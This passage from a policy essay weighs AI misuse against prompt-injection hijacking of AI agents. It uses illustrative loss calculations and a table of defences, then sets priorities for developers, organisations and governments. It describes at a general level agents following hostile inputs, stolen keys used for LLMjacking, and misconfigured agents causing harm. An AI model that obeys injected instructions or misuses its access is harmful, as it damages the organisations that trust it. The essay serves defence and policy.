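Anterola and colleagues' formula for initial access can show the effect. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting in by phishing and, independently, a 10% chance of getting in through a software flaw. The chance that at least one works is

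1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.1) = 19%

If the company then deploys an agent that gives the attacker another 10% chance, the total rises to about 27%. The later steps may also become easier, because the agent may already have access to systems that an ordinary intruder would have to reach one by one.

Each threat can also aid the other. Criminals can use a model to write prompt injections against agents. Malware on a programmer's machine can steal the keys to AI tools, which thieves use for LLMjacking, or running models at the account holder's expense. This gives the attacker a better model for the next campaign.

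Better models raise both risks, though not necessarily equally. Suppose a new generation doubles the success rate of attack campaigns in the earlier example, so the expected loss from misuse rises from $10 million to $20 million. Suppose it also makes agents half as likely to follow a hostile input, but each hijacked agent does twice as much damage. The expected loss from compromise stays at $10 million. If owners respond by giving twice as many agents the same kind of access, that loss rises to $20 million too. So progress in resisting injection may not make organisations safer if it leads them to trust agents with more.

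### Which measures work against which threat

| Measure | Against misuse | Against agent compromise | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Block many harmful requests to hosted models, but not to open-weight ones | Catch some injected instructions, but don't limit the damage from the rest | Developers, and organisations that add their own detectors |
| Vetting | Keeps looser safeguards from most attackers | Has little effect, because the attacker uses the victim's agent | Developers |
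| Least privilege | Limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account | Limits what a hijacked agent can do | Organisations |
| Isolation | Slows an intruder who tries to move between systems | Keeps a hijacked agent away from valuable systems | Organisations, and developers during tests |
| Fast patching | Closes known flaws before attackers use them | Fixes flaws in agent software and makes it harder to go further, but doesn't stop injection | Software makers and organisations |

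Least privilege, isolation and fast patching work against both threats, and they also limit the harm from a misconfigured agent. Classifiers and vetting are narrower, and vetting does nothing about an operator's mistake. But nothing an ordinary company does can replace them, because a criminal who finds one company harder to attack still has the model and can choose another victim.

### Priorities for a developer

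A developer of a frontier model should put misuse first, whichever threat is larger, because only the developer can decide who gets the model, block harmful requests on its servers and close accounts. It should also prioritize isolation during its own tests, since outsiders can't control its test environment.

Resistance to injection should come close behind, because the developer's model is a shared component. A weakness in one popular model can affect thousands of customers at once, none of whom can retrain it, and an improvement reaches all of them. The developer can also make narrow permissions the default, so that customers have to choose to give an agent more access.

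The order of priority is different for a company that publishes open weights. It has no user accounts to close, so most of its influence over misuse ends at release, and its main decision is whether and when to publish. Training the model to resist prompt injection still works after release for anyone who uses the model unaltered. An agent's owner has no reason to remove that training, whereas a criminal has reason to remove safeguards against misuse.

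### Priorities for an organisation that runs agents

For most organisations, ordinary security should come first. The exception is restricting agents that have broad access, which is usually cheap and doesn't need to wait until every old server has been replaced. An organisation can begin by listing its agents, including those employees have adopted on their own, and removing any access an agent doesn't need. Agents that read outsiders' messages and can also move money or change important records deserve attention first.

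The value of each measure depends on the number of agents. Suppose that faster patching halves the success rate of attack campaigns against the group with 10,000 agents, which saves $5 million a year. It also reduces the loss per hijacking from $20,000 to $15,000, because attackers can't get as far afterwards. That saves another $2.5 million, for a total of $7.5 million. Least privilege for agents reduces the loss per hijacking to $2,000 and saves $9 million, so it is worth more than patching. With 1,000 agents, least privilege saves only $0.9 million, while patching still saves $5.25 million. The two measures are worth the same at about 7,700 agents.

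The group should then divide each saving by its cost. If restricting 1,000 agents costs $100,000 and faster patching costs $2 million a year, restricting the agents saves $9 for each dollar spent and patching saves about $2.60. Both are worthwhile, but restricting the agents should come first because it is so much cheaper, even though it saves less in total. These numbers are also invented, and a company that records its own incidents can replace them with better ones.

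An organisation that uses no AI agents can ignore agent compromise in its own systems, but not at its suppliers. One that depends heavily on a single vendor's agents should also know how to switch them off and keep working.

### Priorities for a government

A government should put misuse of AI against essential services first, because the public bears most of the harm when the electricity supply or a hospital fails. Much of the work is ordinary security for organizations that can't pay for it themselves. The UK government has started with its own systems, where two pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. This is a good use of the technology because the government can fix the flaws it finds in its own software.

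Governments also have a role in agent security because responsibility is divided among the company that makes the model, the one that builds the agent and the one that runs it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands and argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't deal with it adequately. They also find that the Act contains little on malicious misuse, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive measures against it. A law could at least specify who has to warn the victims when an agent causes harm.

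A government could help most by counting incidents, because companies rarely have a reason to publish their failures and no single company sees every incident. A short mandatory report could record whether the attackers used AI, whether they hijacked an agent, whether an agent acted with no attacker, and what the incident cost. After a few years, insurers and researchers would have the frequencies and losses they now have to guess.

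In October 2026, the UK was still only considering a duty to report incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, pointed out that the duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not to AI companies. That would miss much of the evidence. A hospital can report that an intruder came in through a supplier's agent, but it may never learn whether the agent was hijacked or misconfigured. The supplier and the model's developer are much more likely to have records that show which happened.
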